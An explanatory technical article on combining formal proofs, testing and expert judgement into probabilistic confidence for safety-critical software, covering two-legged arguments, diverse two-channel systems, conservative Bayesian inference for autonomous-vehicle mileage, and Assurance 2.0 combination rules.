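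In another of their examples, errors in the specification and the oracle are positively associated. Each has an 80% chance of being right, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if they were independent. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, the test alone 0.074, and the two together 0.062. Adding a formal proof to a completed test therefore reduces the doubt by about a sixth, which may not justify a large verification effort.

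### How good results can lower confidence

In this model, evidence that looks entirely favourable can make the assessor less confident. Littlewood and Wright give an example that uses only the test leg. The assessor starts with 0.996 confidence that the pfd is below one in 1,000. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the assessor's confidence falls to 0.668.

This assessor believed the software was good but not perfect. If the specification was right, the pfd was probably around one in 2,500, comfortably below the target. At that rate, 17,921 tests should produce about seven failures, and under the assessor's beliefs a clean run has less than a 1% chance if the oracle is working. An oracle that cannot detect failures would report a clean run every time. A clean run therefore raises the assessor's probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor also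 believes that a wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and that if the specification is wrong, the software fails on about a third of demands. The clean run therefore makes the assessor less confident in the software too.

A successful proof can lower confidence in the same way. In another example, the assessor thinks that software built to a correct specification has only about a 0.14% chance of being perfect. If the proof succeeds, it is more likely that the specification was too lax to catch any faults, so the assessor's confidence drops from 0.9997 to 0.771.

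A successful proof can weaken an argument that already has a clean test, even with fairly ordinary numbers, if the specification and oracle are always both right or both wrong. This is the result that matters most for Defence Standard 00-55. The table applies the settings of one of Littlewood and Wright's plots to 10,000 imagined systems. When the specification is right, the proof wrongly rejects 10% of perfect systems and wrongly passes 10% of faulty ones.

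| Systems remaining | Before any evidence | After a clean test | After a clean test and a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and oracle right, software perfect | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Specification and oracle right, software faulty | 4,000 | 713 | 71 |
| Specification and oracle wrong | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,713 | 5,671 |
| Of these, pfd above one in 1,000 | 2,061 | 592 | 589 |
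| Doubt | 0.206 | 0.088 | 0.104 |

Nearly all the dangerous systems that pass the test have a wrong specification, and the proof cannot reject any of those. It rejects about 1,040 systems with a correct specification, almost all of which meet the target, so dangerous systems make up a larger share of the systems that remain.

Littlewood and Wright also found a much larger effect. In their most striking case, 10,006 clean tests raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.9996, and adding the proof lowers it to 0.967. The proof alone would have raised confidence from 0.80 to 0.966, so each leg is good evidence on its own. They concede that the beliefs behind this case look unrealistic. The assessor is almost certain that the specification is right, yet gives real weight to the possibility that the software fails on nearly every demand.

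They found no case in which adding a helpful clean test to a helpful proof lowered confidence, and they conjecture that this cannot happen in their model. But the test can add almost nothing to the proof. In one example, 19,921 clean tests would raise confidence from 0.591 to 0.708 on their own, but when added to a proof they raise it only from 0.67018 to 0.67025.

### Which results depend on the conservative assumptions

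Littlewood and Wright found several of these reversals through a numerical search, so the examples show that reversals are possible but not how common they are. They state that the paper concerns "what might happen, rather than what will happen" when real experts judge real systems. They leave open whether a competent expert would ever hold the beliefs needed for a reversal, and whether the conservative assumptions created some of the effects.

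Changing those assumptions and recalculating shows that confidence falls from 0.996 to 0.668 only if a wrong oracle misses every failure. If it detected one failure in 100, the same 17,921 tests would raise confidence to about 0.9999. The systems this assessor is worried about fail on a third of all demands, so even a very poor oracle would have detected some failures.

The range from 0.00022 to 0.098 is much more robust. If a wrong oracle detects one failure in 100, the upper figure falls only to about 0.091, because the faulty systems in that example fail about once in 1,000 demands and the oracle has few failures to detect. Even if it detects half of all failures, the remaining doubt is about 0.004, roughly 16 times the lower figure. The table's example of a proof weakening a test is more sensitive, and the effect disappears if a wrong specification lets through fewer than about 78% of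 systems.

Random misses may also be the wrong way to relax the model, because mistakes in requirements are usually systematic. If the shuttle's engineers have underestimated the braking delay, their oracle will accept every report that comes slightly too late. It may catch other failures, but it will miss all of this kind, as the model assumes.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) adapted the testing half of the network with milder assumptions. Their bad oracle passes an incorrect system 30% of the time and a correct one 50% of the time. Because a bad oracle now raises many false alarms, a clean test increases confidence in the oracle, so the odd result with 17,921 tests cannot arise in that form. They keep the link between specification and oracle, giving the oracle only a 2% chance of being right if the specification is wrong.

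Bloomfield and Rushby then add a check that the specification is testable before testing begins, and report that the chance of an incorrect system passing falls from 33% to 13%. The 33% cannot be right, since no entry in their table lets an incorrect system pass more than 30% of the time. With their printed inputs, the chance falls from about 14% to about 8%. The check lowers the chance in both cases, and they say the inputs were "plucked from the air". They still cite Littlewood and Wright's network as a way to combine testing with formal verification when the two depend on each other.

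Other work has avoided some of the reversals by changing the claim. Perfect software passes every test, whatever the oracle is like, so

P(perfect | clean test) = P(perfect) / P(clean test) ≥ P(perfect)

A failure-free test can therefore never reduce confidence that software is perfect, and Littlewood and Wright show that this still holds when a proof has already succeeded. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) combine prior confidence that a system has few or no critical faults with failure-free tests. Bishop and colleagues, including Littlewood and Wright, simplify the problem differently and reason from an expert's single claim about a failure probability.

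### Where the test should get its requirements

The safest conclusion is that the proof and the test should take their requirements from different documents. If the engineers derive the oracle from the formal specification, a mistake in the specification carries over to the oracle, and the argument moves towards the 0.098 end of the range. The practice is tempting because a formal specification is precise and easy to turn into an automatic check.

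Bloomfield and Littlewood describe judging the tests against the engineering requirements instead. The proof assumes that the formal specification captured those requirements, and a test with no failures then gives some evidence that it did. For the shuttle's braking software, the engineers could set up obstacles on a track and record whether the vehicle touches them. An underestimated braking delay would show up as a collision. For the simulated tests, someone who has not read the formal specification could write the oracle from the list of hazards.

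Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that legs designed to avoid each other's weaknesses will have to rest on weaker assumptions, and so will need more evidence to reach the same confidence. A few hundred track runs are also far fewer than the 4,602 the shuttle's target requires.

Using separate people and documents does not make the legs independent either. Littlewood and Wright recall that theory and experiments on diverse software had shown independence to be "extremely elusive". Bloomfield and Littlewood point to physics, where researchers around the world measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and checked one another's results, but still overestimated the accuracy of their figures.

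## How a proof can be turned into a probability and reduce the testing required

When engineers prove and test the same software, one misunderstanding can make both results wrong. They can sometimes gain more by testing one component and proving another. They test the complex component that does the job to estimate how often it fails, and prove the simple component that backs it up. If an assessor can turn the proof into a probability that the backup contains a dangerous fault, multiplying that probability by the complex component's failure rate gives an upper bound on the failure rate of the whole system.

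### A reactor with a simple backup

The idea goes back to the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which has two protection systems that can each shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare capacity. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software was free of faults, but having a simpler backup helped persuade regulators to accept it. This secondary system is hard-wired and does far less, so engineers might have been able to argue that its design contained no faults.

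A regulator is unlikely to accept that as certain, but might accept it as highly probable. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how useful such a probability would be. They call a component perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs, and "possibly perfect" if someone can make a believable case that it is perfect. The probability of imperfection is the probability that the component contains a fault that could ever cause a critical failure in use.

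A proof that a component meets its formal specification is evidence that the component is perfect, but it is not conclusive, because the specification may have left out a hazard. A component can also be perfect while violating a minor requirement unrelated to safety. The assessor therefore has to judge the strength of the proof as evidence, which depends on whether the specification captures the critical properties, whether the proof covers the running code or only the design, how complex the component is, and how far the assessor trusts the tools. Tests are also evidence of perfection, but only if every test passes, since one failure would show that the component is imperfect.

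Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a well-verified component. They admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities, so their example uses the cautious end of the range.

### Why the two numbers can be multiplied

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Write pA for the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB for the probability that B is imperfect. If A works, the system is safe. If A fails and B is perfect, B makes the system safe. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about that case, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

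P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

If A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 1,000 and B has a probability of imperfection of one in 100, the system's pfd is at most one in 100,000.

The last step treats the two events as independent. This is usually a mistake with software, but it is justified here because B either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. Knowing which doesn't help the assessor predict whether A will fail on a given demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns, one containing demands and the other containing all the programs that B's development process might have produced.

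Suppose 100 teams each build a version of B, and one team leaves a fault in it. In 99 of the systems, B always works, so the system never fails. The remaining system is no worse than A alone, so it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The average over all 100 is therefore at most one in 100,000, but this doesn't mean that any particular system fails that often. An operator who buys one has a 99% chance of getting a system that never fails and a 1% chance of getting one whose backup may be useless.

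Two ordinary channels, both of which fail occasionally, don't allow this multiplication. In an invented example, one demand in 100 arises in fog. Each channel fails on a tenth of the foggy demands, independently of the other, and on no others. Each therefore has a pfd of one in 1,000, and multiplying the two gives one in a million. But both channels fail on a hundredth of the foggy demands, which is one in 10,000 of all demands and 100 times worse. The general formula is

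P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

where θ is a channel's chance of failing on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. Engineers seldom know the covariance. The bound for a possibly perfect backup doesn't need it, because it already assumes that a faulty B fails on all of A's difficult demands.

This can save a great deal of testing. With the uniform prior used earlier for the shuttle's detector, the chance of a failure on the next demand after n failure-free demands is 1/(n + 2). Channel A's chance of failure therefore falls to one in 1,000 after 998 failure-free demands. To reach one in 100,000 by testing alone, engineers would need 99,998 failure-free demands.

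### Doubts that affect both channels

An assessor doesn't know pA and pB exactly, and beliefs about them tend to be correlated, as beliefs about the proof and the test were in the two-legged argument. If A fails in testing, the assessor may also trust B less.

This link makes the simple product too optimistic. Suppose the assessor thinks the engineers are equally likely to be good, with pA at 0.0001 and pB at 0.001, or poor, with pA at 0.0019 and pB at 0.019. pA and pB still average one in 1,000 and one in 100, but their product averages about 1.8 in 100,000, nearly twice the product of their averages.

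Littlewood and Rushby don't ask assessors to describe the whole relationship. They ask for a third number, C, which is the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that a common fault makes the system fail on every demand. Provided C is large enough to absorb all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs,

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

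where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for the two channels when there is no common fault. For C they suggest one in 100,000, borrowing a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With the same figures for the channels, the bound is about two in 100,000, or one in 50,000.

After that, improving the channels barely lowers the bound. If engineers reduced both figures to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would stay just above one in 100,000.

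The suggested value of C is also hard to defend if taken literally, because it requires the assessor to be 99.999% sure that the two channels share no serious misunderstanding. A less demanding reading is possible, because a shared fault will rarely cause failure on every demand. A 1% chance of a shared fault that affects one demand in 1,000 adds the same one in 100,000 to the probability of failure on a demand.

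Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid the third number. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the method as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below one in 100 million. This holds however the assessor's beliefs about A and B are related. But it leaves up to 15% doubt, and puts no limit on how high the system's pfd could be if the claim is false.

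### Monitors that act when they should not

A backup can also do harm by acting when it isn't needed. At Sizewell B, either system can shut down a healthy reactor, which is expensive but safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe shutdown, so designers may use a monitor instead. The main channel flies the aircraft, and the monitor raises an alarm when it detects a violation of a safety property, so that another system can take over.

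Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound for each kind of failure:

rate of missed failures ≤ M₁ + FA × PB₁

rate of needless alarms ≤ M₂ + FB × PB₂

FA is the main channel's failure rate. The monitor is imperfect if it would ever miss a failure (probability PB₁) or ever raise a needless alarm (probability PB₂). FB is how often an imperfect monitor raises needless alarms. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the monitor shares with the main channel, such as sensors.

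For missed failures, a PB₁ of one in 1,000 cuts the risk considerably, because it multiplies an already low failure rate. Needless alarms come from the monitor alone, so if they have serious consequences, the engineers may need a PB₂ of around one in a million. Testing the monitor can make a higher PB₂ acceptable, because a run of tests without false alarms is evidence that even an imperfect monitor would rarely give one. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that with an FB of about one in 1,000, a PB₂ of about one in 1,000 might be enough.

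Two incidents show that the choice of property to monitor can matter more than whether the monitor works perfectly. In the first, in 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the connection, exactly as its designers had specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were still trying to regain control.

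In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms, and suggest that the aircraft should have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have given an earlier warning and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

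Whether a property is a good sign of danger varies with the situation, so Littlewood and Rushby say engineers should measure this as a reliability and not include it in the probability of perfection.

### Backups that are almost perfect

Testing is a weak way to show that a component is perfect, because a component with a pfd of one in a billion will pass any test that engineers have time to run, just as a perfect one will. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) studied how failure-free running should change an assessor's belief in perfection when the assessor can state only part of that belief. In the worst case that the stated beliefs allow, every imperfect version has a pfd too small to notice, so even an endless series of failure-free tests does not raise confidence in perfection.

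In 2017 Zhao and colleagues replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a pfd below a very small number ε. Their example is a reactor that makes two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. If ε is one in 10,000, there is a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, so the operator would probably never notice the difference from a perfect system. Clean tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, because they do rule out larger pfds.

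The bound for the whole system gains a term:

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

where pB is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. The new term allows for B's rare failures, and assumes that they all happen when A fails too.

This extra term can cancel most of the benefit. With one in 1,000 for A, one in 100 for B and the reactor example's ε of one in 10,000, the bound is about one in 9,200, roughly 11 times worse than the figure for a possibly perfect backup. An ε of one in a million would lower the bound to about 1.1 in 100,000, but testing B to that level would take millions of failure-free demands. Zhao and colleagues report that their bound is the less conservative of the two for some combinations of parameters, so an assessor would have to calculate both.

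### Starting a test with confidence from a proof

A proof can also reduce testing by giving the assessor some confidence before the test begins, which Bayes' theorem combines with the test results. But the theorem requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. A verification report might justify "90% confidence that the failure rate is below ε", but not the exact shape of the distribution. If the assessor picks a distribution for convenience, the result may depend on details that nobody has evidence for, especially when the test produces few or no failures.

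With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor doesn't have to choose a full prior and states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less demanding limit p. After n trials without failure, the worst prior contains only two possibilities. Systems that meet the goal only just meet it, with a failure rate of exactly ε. All the others sit just above p, where they are unacceptable but as likely as possible to pass the test. The guaranteed confidence is therefore

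θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Any other prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs would give at least this much. The guarantee applies only to the question the assessor asked. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst prior for a confidence bound differs from the worst prior for an average failure rate. Using one in place of the other gives overly optimistic answers, even though the assessor meant to be cautious.

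### How many miles a vehicle must drive

The 2020 paper applies the method to road testing. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that an automated vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as those drivers.

Zhao and colleagues suppose that the developer's goal is a vehicle 100 times safer than a human driver. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If the assessor is 10% confident, the vehicle needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

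The saving is large because the assessor starts close to the target. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the driving only has to roughly double them. If the assessor starts at 10%, the driving has to multiply the odds by 171. By the same formula, the method requires fewer miles than RAND's only if the assessor starts with roughly even odds or better.

The required test distances become practical for less demanding targets. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 miles, an assessor with 90% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000 needs about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 by RAND's method. But no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a rate lower than the original goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is that low.

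If the vehicle that had driven 69 million fatality-free miles then had one death, its developer would need about 1.5 billion more fatality-free miles, by the paper's formula, to restore 95% confidence in the same claim. This follows from a second assumption, that no vehicle can have a fatality rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the worst prior places the safe vehicles at that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is unsafe.

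The size of this penalty depends heavily on the floor. In one of the paper's examples, with a stricter target, a vehicle with one death on its record needs 3.88 billion miles. If the floor were one in 10¹² miles instead, it would need about 2.2 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also ask what happens when a vehicle moves to a new city or receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the change does no harm, all the old miles count. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, a vehicle with 69 million clean miles needs another 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million more, which exceeds the original 69 million. The original assessment started from 90% confidence in the safety goal, while the new one starts only from the weaker belief that the change made nothing worse.

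All these savings depend on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a safety subsystem that does something simple, such as bringing the car to a stop, and uses no machine learning. Engineers could verify such a subsystem by conventional means. The assessor would then look at how many similar systems, with similar proofs, had turned out after long use to be free of safety faults. (The ways in which proofs have gone wrong would also belong in that record.)

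Such a record seems hard to obtain for the goal in the example. The goal is a rate of one fatal event in about 9.2 billion miles, so a fleet would have to drive several times that distance before anyone could tell whether it had met the goal. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, says that how to support strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem".

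### Later refinements

The road-testing formula assumes that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If failures come in clusters, a long failure-free run may only mean that the vehicle has not yet met the conditions that cause them. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, failure-free miles first raise the guaranteed confidence and eventually lower it.

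Oddly, a few isolated failures can prevent the decline, because they show that the vehicle's failures don't all come in one long cluster. A chance that the system is perfect also prevents it. If the assessor gives a 70% probability to the system being perfect and 10% to its failures clustering, confidence rises towards a ceiling of about 87.5% without falling back. A proof therefore has a value that extra testing can't replace, but Salako and Zhao don't expect vehicle software to be free of faults, because it relies on machine learning.

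Records of failures may also be too vague. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. Whether the log distinguishes the two matters only once the monitor has failed. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know which kind it was can regain 95% confidence with further failure-free operation, but an assessor who does know may never regain it, because the stated beliefs allowed for good monitors that never make that kind of mistake, and the failure rules those out.

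If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, recovery becomes possible again, but in one case it takes about 1,000 times as much failure-free operation as the assessor would calculate from a log that omits the type. An assessor who ignores the type of failure can therefore get an optimistic answer even with a conservative method.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises the guaranteed confidence that the summer failure rate is below one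 in 1,000 from 0.844 to 0.899.

Those confidence figures appear too high. With no winter evidence, the two-point formula above gives 0.827 after 200 summer scenarios, and the prior behind that result is consistent with the extra beliefs about winter. With all 1,000 winter scenarios, one prior that satisfies every stated belief gives only 0.847. The general approach may well be sound, but an assessor should recalculate that exchange rate before relying on it.

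Operators can also build confidence in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with limited use, so few people are exposed while confidence is low. Safe operation at each stage then supports a prediction covering a slightly longer period for the next.

### When the backup sees through the same sensors

For the campus shuttle, the obvious backup is a simple emergency brake with a proved controller. If that controller gets the positions of obstacles from the same neural network as the main controller, then when the network misses a bollard, neither controller receives its position and the shuttle hits it. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, so does the whole system, however small the probability that the emergency brake's logic is imperfect. In Littlewood and Rushby's formulas, these misses belong in C or M₁, the terms for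 what the two channels share, which the proof does not reduce.

Designs like this are common. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, reports that most of the monitors it covers act close to the perception function, often using its inputs or outputs directly. The monitor in Salako and Muhammad's example also receives tracks of nearby objects, so it cannot detect an object that was never tracked. The object may also be missing from the log, and then nobody counts the failure. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about the correct labels out of their model.

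The same weakness affects the mileage figures. A proof of the safety subsystem's logic can't justify 90% confidence in a low death rate if most of the people killed would be pedestrians the shared perception had missed. An assessor who therefore lowers that confidence to 10% needs 476 million miles instead of 69 million.

Engineers can give the emergency brake a sensor of its own, such as a radar. Conventional monitors already work in this way, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which describes them as using redundant sources of observation to check safety rules. But a radar sometimes misses things as well, so the backup as a whole is no longer possibly perfect. Only its logic is, and the bound becomes

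P(collision) ≤ P(main channel fails and radar misses) + P(main channel fails) × P(backup logic is imperfect)

The proof keeps the second term small. With one in 1,000 for the main channel and one in 100 for the logic, that term is one in 100,000. The first term has the same problem as two ordinary channels. If the radar misses one obstacle in 100 and its misses are independent of the camera's, this term is also one in 100,000. If the radar misses half of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because thin, low objects are difficult for both, the term is one in 2,000, and the second sensor only halves the collision rate.

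The engineers can't prove that the camera and the radar rarely fail together, for the same reason that they can't prove the detector correct, so they have to test the pair on the same obstacles. By the uniform-prior calculation, showing that both sensors miss the same obstacle less than once in 100,000 obstacles takes about 100,000 obstacles without a joint miss, roughly as many as the engineers would have needed without a proof.

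## How confidence is calculated across a whole safety case, and whether the numbers can be trusted

The shuttle's safety case now contains a proof, a test and several judgements about brakes, labels and weather, and an assessor trusts each of them to a different degree. To decide whether they are enough together, engineers can read and debate the argument, or they can give each part a probability and calculate their confidence in the top claim.

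Bloomfield and Rushby provide rules for this calculation as part of Assurance 2.0, their approach to safety cases, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The current rules date from December 2025, and Bloomfield and Rushby released a revised report in March 2026. They present the numbers as a supplement to two other checks, which come first.

### Logic and objections before numbers

An Assurance 2.0 argument consists of blocks. Each block has a parent claim, one or more subclaims that support it and, in most cases, a sideclaim, a stated condition that must hold for the step from subclaims to parent claim to be sound. In the shuttle's main block, the subclaims are the detection goal and the braking goal. The sideclaim would be that "reported by 18 m" means the same in both, and that the shuttle has no other way of hitting a stationary obstacle.

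Evidence enters the argument as two claims. The first records what the engineers measured, for example that the detector reported all 4,602 test obstacles by 18 m. The second states what they infer from that result, here that the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. To judge this inference, assessors compare how likely the result would be if the second claim were true with how likely it would be if that claim were false. A detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 is about 63 times as likely to pass this test as one that misses one in 1,000.

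The assessors first check whether the subclaims and sideclaim, if true, guarantee the parent claim, and whether the evidence is good enough to accept each of them as true. They then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step. One defeater for the shuttle is that the people who labelled the test images missed the same grey bollards as the detector. The engineers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small risks can add up, so ten unresolved minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be tolerable when 100 would not be.

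The search for defeaters is partly meant to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's existing beliefs. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

Confidence is calculated only for an argument that passes both checks. The statement "99% confidence that the pfd is below one in 1,000" contains two probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby call the one in 1,000 internal, because it is part of the claim, and the 99% external, because it is about the claim. Engineers use ordinary probability theory to carry internal probabilities through an argument. The rules below are for external ones.

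### The rules for combining confidence

In the simplest block, one subclaim supports a parent claim. Suppose an assessor has 80% confidence in the subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and 95% in the inference from the subclaim to the parent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the three, which gives 68.4%.

The earlier rules for a block with several subclaims always multiplied their confidences or, more cautiously, added up their doubts and subtracted the total from 100%. Both methods greatly reduce confidence in large arguments. Twenty independent subclaims at 95% each give 36% by multiplication and 0% by adding doubts. The new rules depend on why the block has several subclaims.

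Two diverse methods may support the same claim, so that one can remove concerns the other leaves. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods go wrong independently, the combined doubt is 5% times 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. This calculation depends on a sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent. If confidence in the sideclaim is 90%, multiplying by it lowers the total to about 89.5%.

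They take the 89.5% figure as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But this is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second favourable result should not lower confidence here. The drop occurs because multiplying by the sideclaim gives no credit to the cases in which the methods turn out to be related. Testing would still support the claim in those cases. If it did so with 95% confidence, the total would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

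**Overlapping support.** If static analysis removes only concerns that testing has already removed, it adds nothing, and the total is the larger figure, 95%. This is one of the Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination when nobody knows how its parts are related:

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

Here a and b are the probabilities of A and B. The bounds can be far apart. Two lines of support at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

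In **partitioned support**, each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard, and confidence in the main claim is a weighted average of confidence in the subclaims. In the report's example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, a second alone for 30%, and everything else, including both together, for 10%. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is multiplied by the 99% confidence in a sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete, which gives 89.6%.

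Support is cumulative when the subclaims must all hold and each builds on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), in which operators must detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case and take the AI system offline, all within a week. The confidences are 48% for detection, 81% for revision given detection, and 56% for taking the system offline given both. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of about 21.8%. Adding the doubts instead (52%, 19% and 44%) gives 115%, which is over 100% and so means a confidence of zero.

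The rule for combining confidence in subclaims can affect the total more than the individual confidence figures do. For three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the report's formulas give totals ranging from 55%, when the doubts of 10%, 15% and 20% are added, to 99.7%, when they are multiplied.

The weighted average can overstate confidence in a parent claim. In the hazard example it gives 90.5%, but if the parent claim is that the system handles all the hazards, its probability cannot exceed the 80% of its least certain subclaim. The second Fréchet bound puts it between 65% and 80%. The average would be correct if exactly one of the three situations were going to arise, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, because it would then give the probability that the system handles that one. It therefore suits a claim about the next encounter on the road, but not a claim that the engineers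 have eliminated every hazard.

### The shuttle under different rules

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have proved the braking controller correct and tested the whole shuttle on obstacles. An assessor is 95% confident that the braking goal holds for the real vehicle. The test makes the assessor 90% confident that the shuttle hits fewer than one in 1,000 of the stationary obstacles it meets. These figures are invented. The rules give very different totals for these two confidence levels.

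| Reading | What it presumes | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | The proof and the test each support the whole claim, and go wrong independently | 99.5% |
| Overlapping | Each supports the whole claim, but one removes no concerns that the other leaves | 95% |
| Partitioned | Braking accounts for 30% of the concerns, which the proof addresses, and the test addresses the other 70% | 91.5% |
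| Cumulative | The claim needs both, and the 90% assumes that the braking goal is true | 85.5% |
| Adding doubts | The claim needs both, and nobody knows how they are related | 85% |

The first two readings are wrong for this claim. The 95% is not confidence in the top claim, because a proof about braking does not cover obstacles that the detector never reports. As explained above, the partitioned reading fails because a top claim that needs both parts cannot have a probability of 91.5% when one part has only 90%.

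Which of the other readings is correct depends on how the engineers ran the test. If they used a simulator whose brakes behave as the proof assumes, the result applies to the real shuttle only if the shuttle meets the braking goal. The cumulative reading is then correct, and the total is 85.5%. If they used a track and the real brakes, the test alone supports the top claim at 90%. The proof can then remove only doubts about braking. If those make up three of the ten percentage points of doubt, the total can rise to 93% at most.

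The diverse reading would suit a narrower claim, that the shuttle stops for every obstacle reported by 18 m, supported by the proof and a series of real braking runs. The engineers would still have to show that the proof and the braking runs are independent. In the two-legged example where a proof and a test each left a doubt of 0.12, multiplying the doubts would have understated the combined doubt by a factor of at least three.

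The differences carry through to the estimate of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formula that allows for the chance that the safety argument is wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the shuttle hits one obstacle in 1,000 if the argument is right and one in 50 if it is wrong. The expected rate is about 1.1 in 1,000 at 99.5% confidence and about 3.8 in 1,000 at 85.5%. In the second case, more than three quarters of the rate comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

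Assessors can also use the rules to decide where more work would help. In the cumulative reading, removing all doubt about the proof would raise the total from 85.5% to 90%, while removing all doubt about the test would raise it to 95%, so further work should go into the test. In the diverse reading, removing all doubt about either one would bring the total to 100%, so the comparison is reliable only if assessors have chosen the right rule.

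### Dempster–Shafer theory and Bayesian networks

A single probability cannot distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor who gives a claim 80% might have found reasons to think it false, or might know too little. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the assessor can assign 0.8 to the claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, and leave the remaining 0.1 uncommitted for lack of evidence. The belief in the claim is then 0.8, and its plausibility, one minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9.

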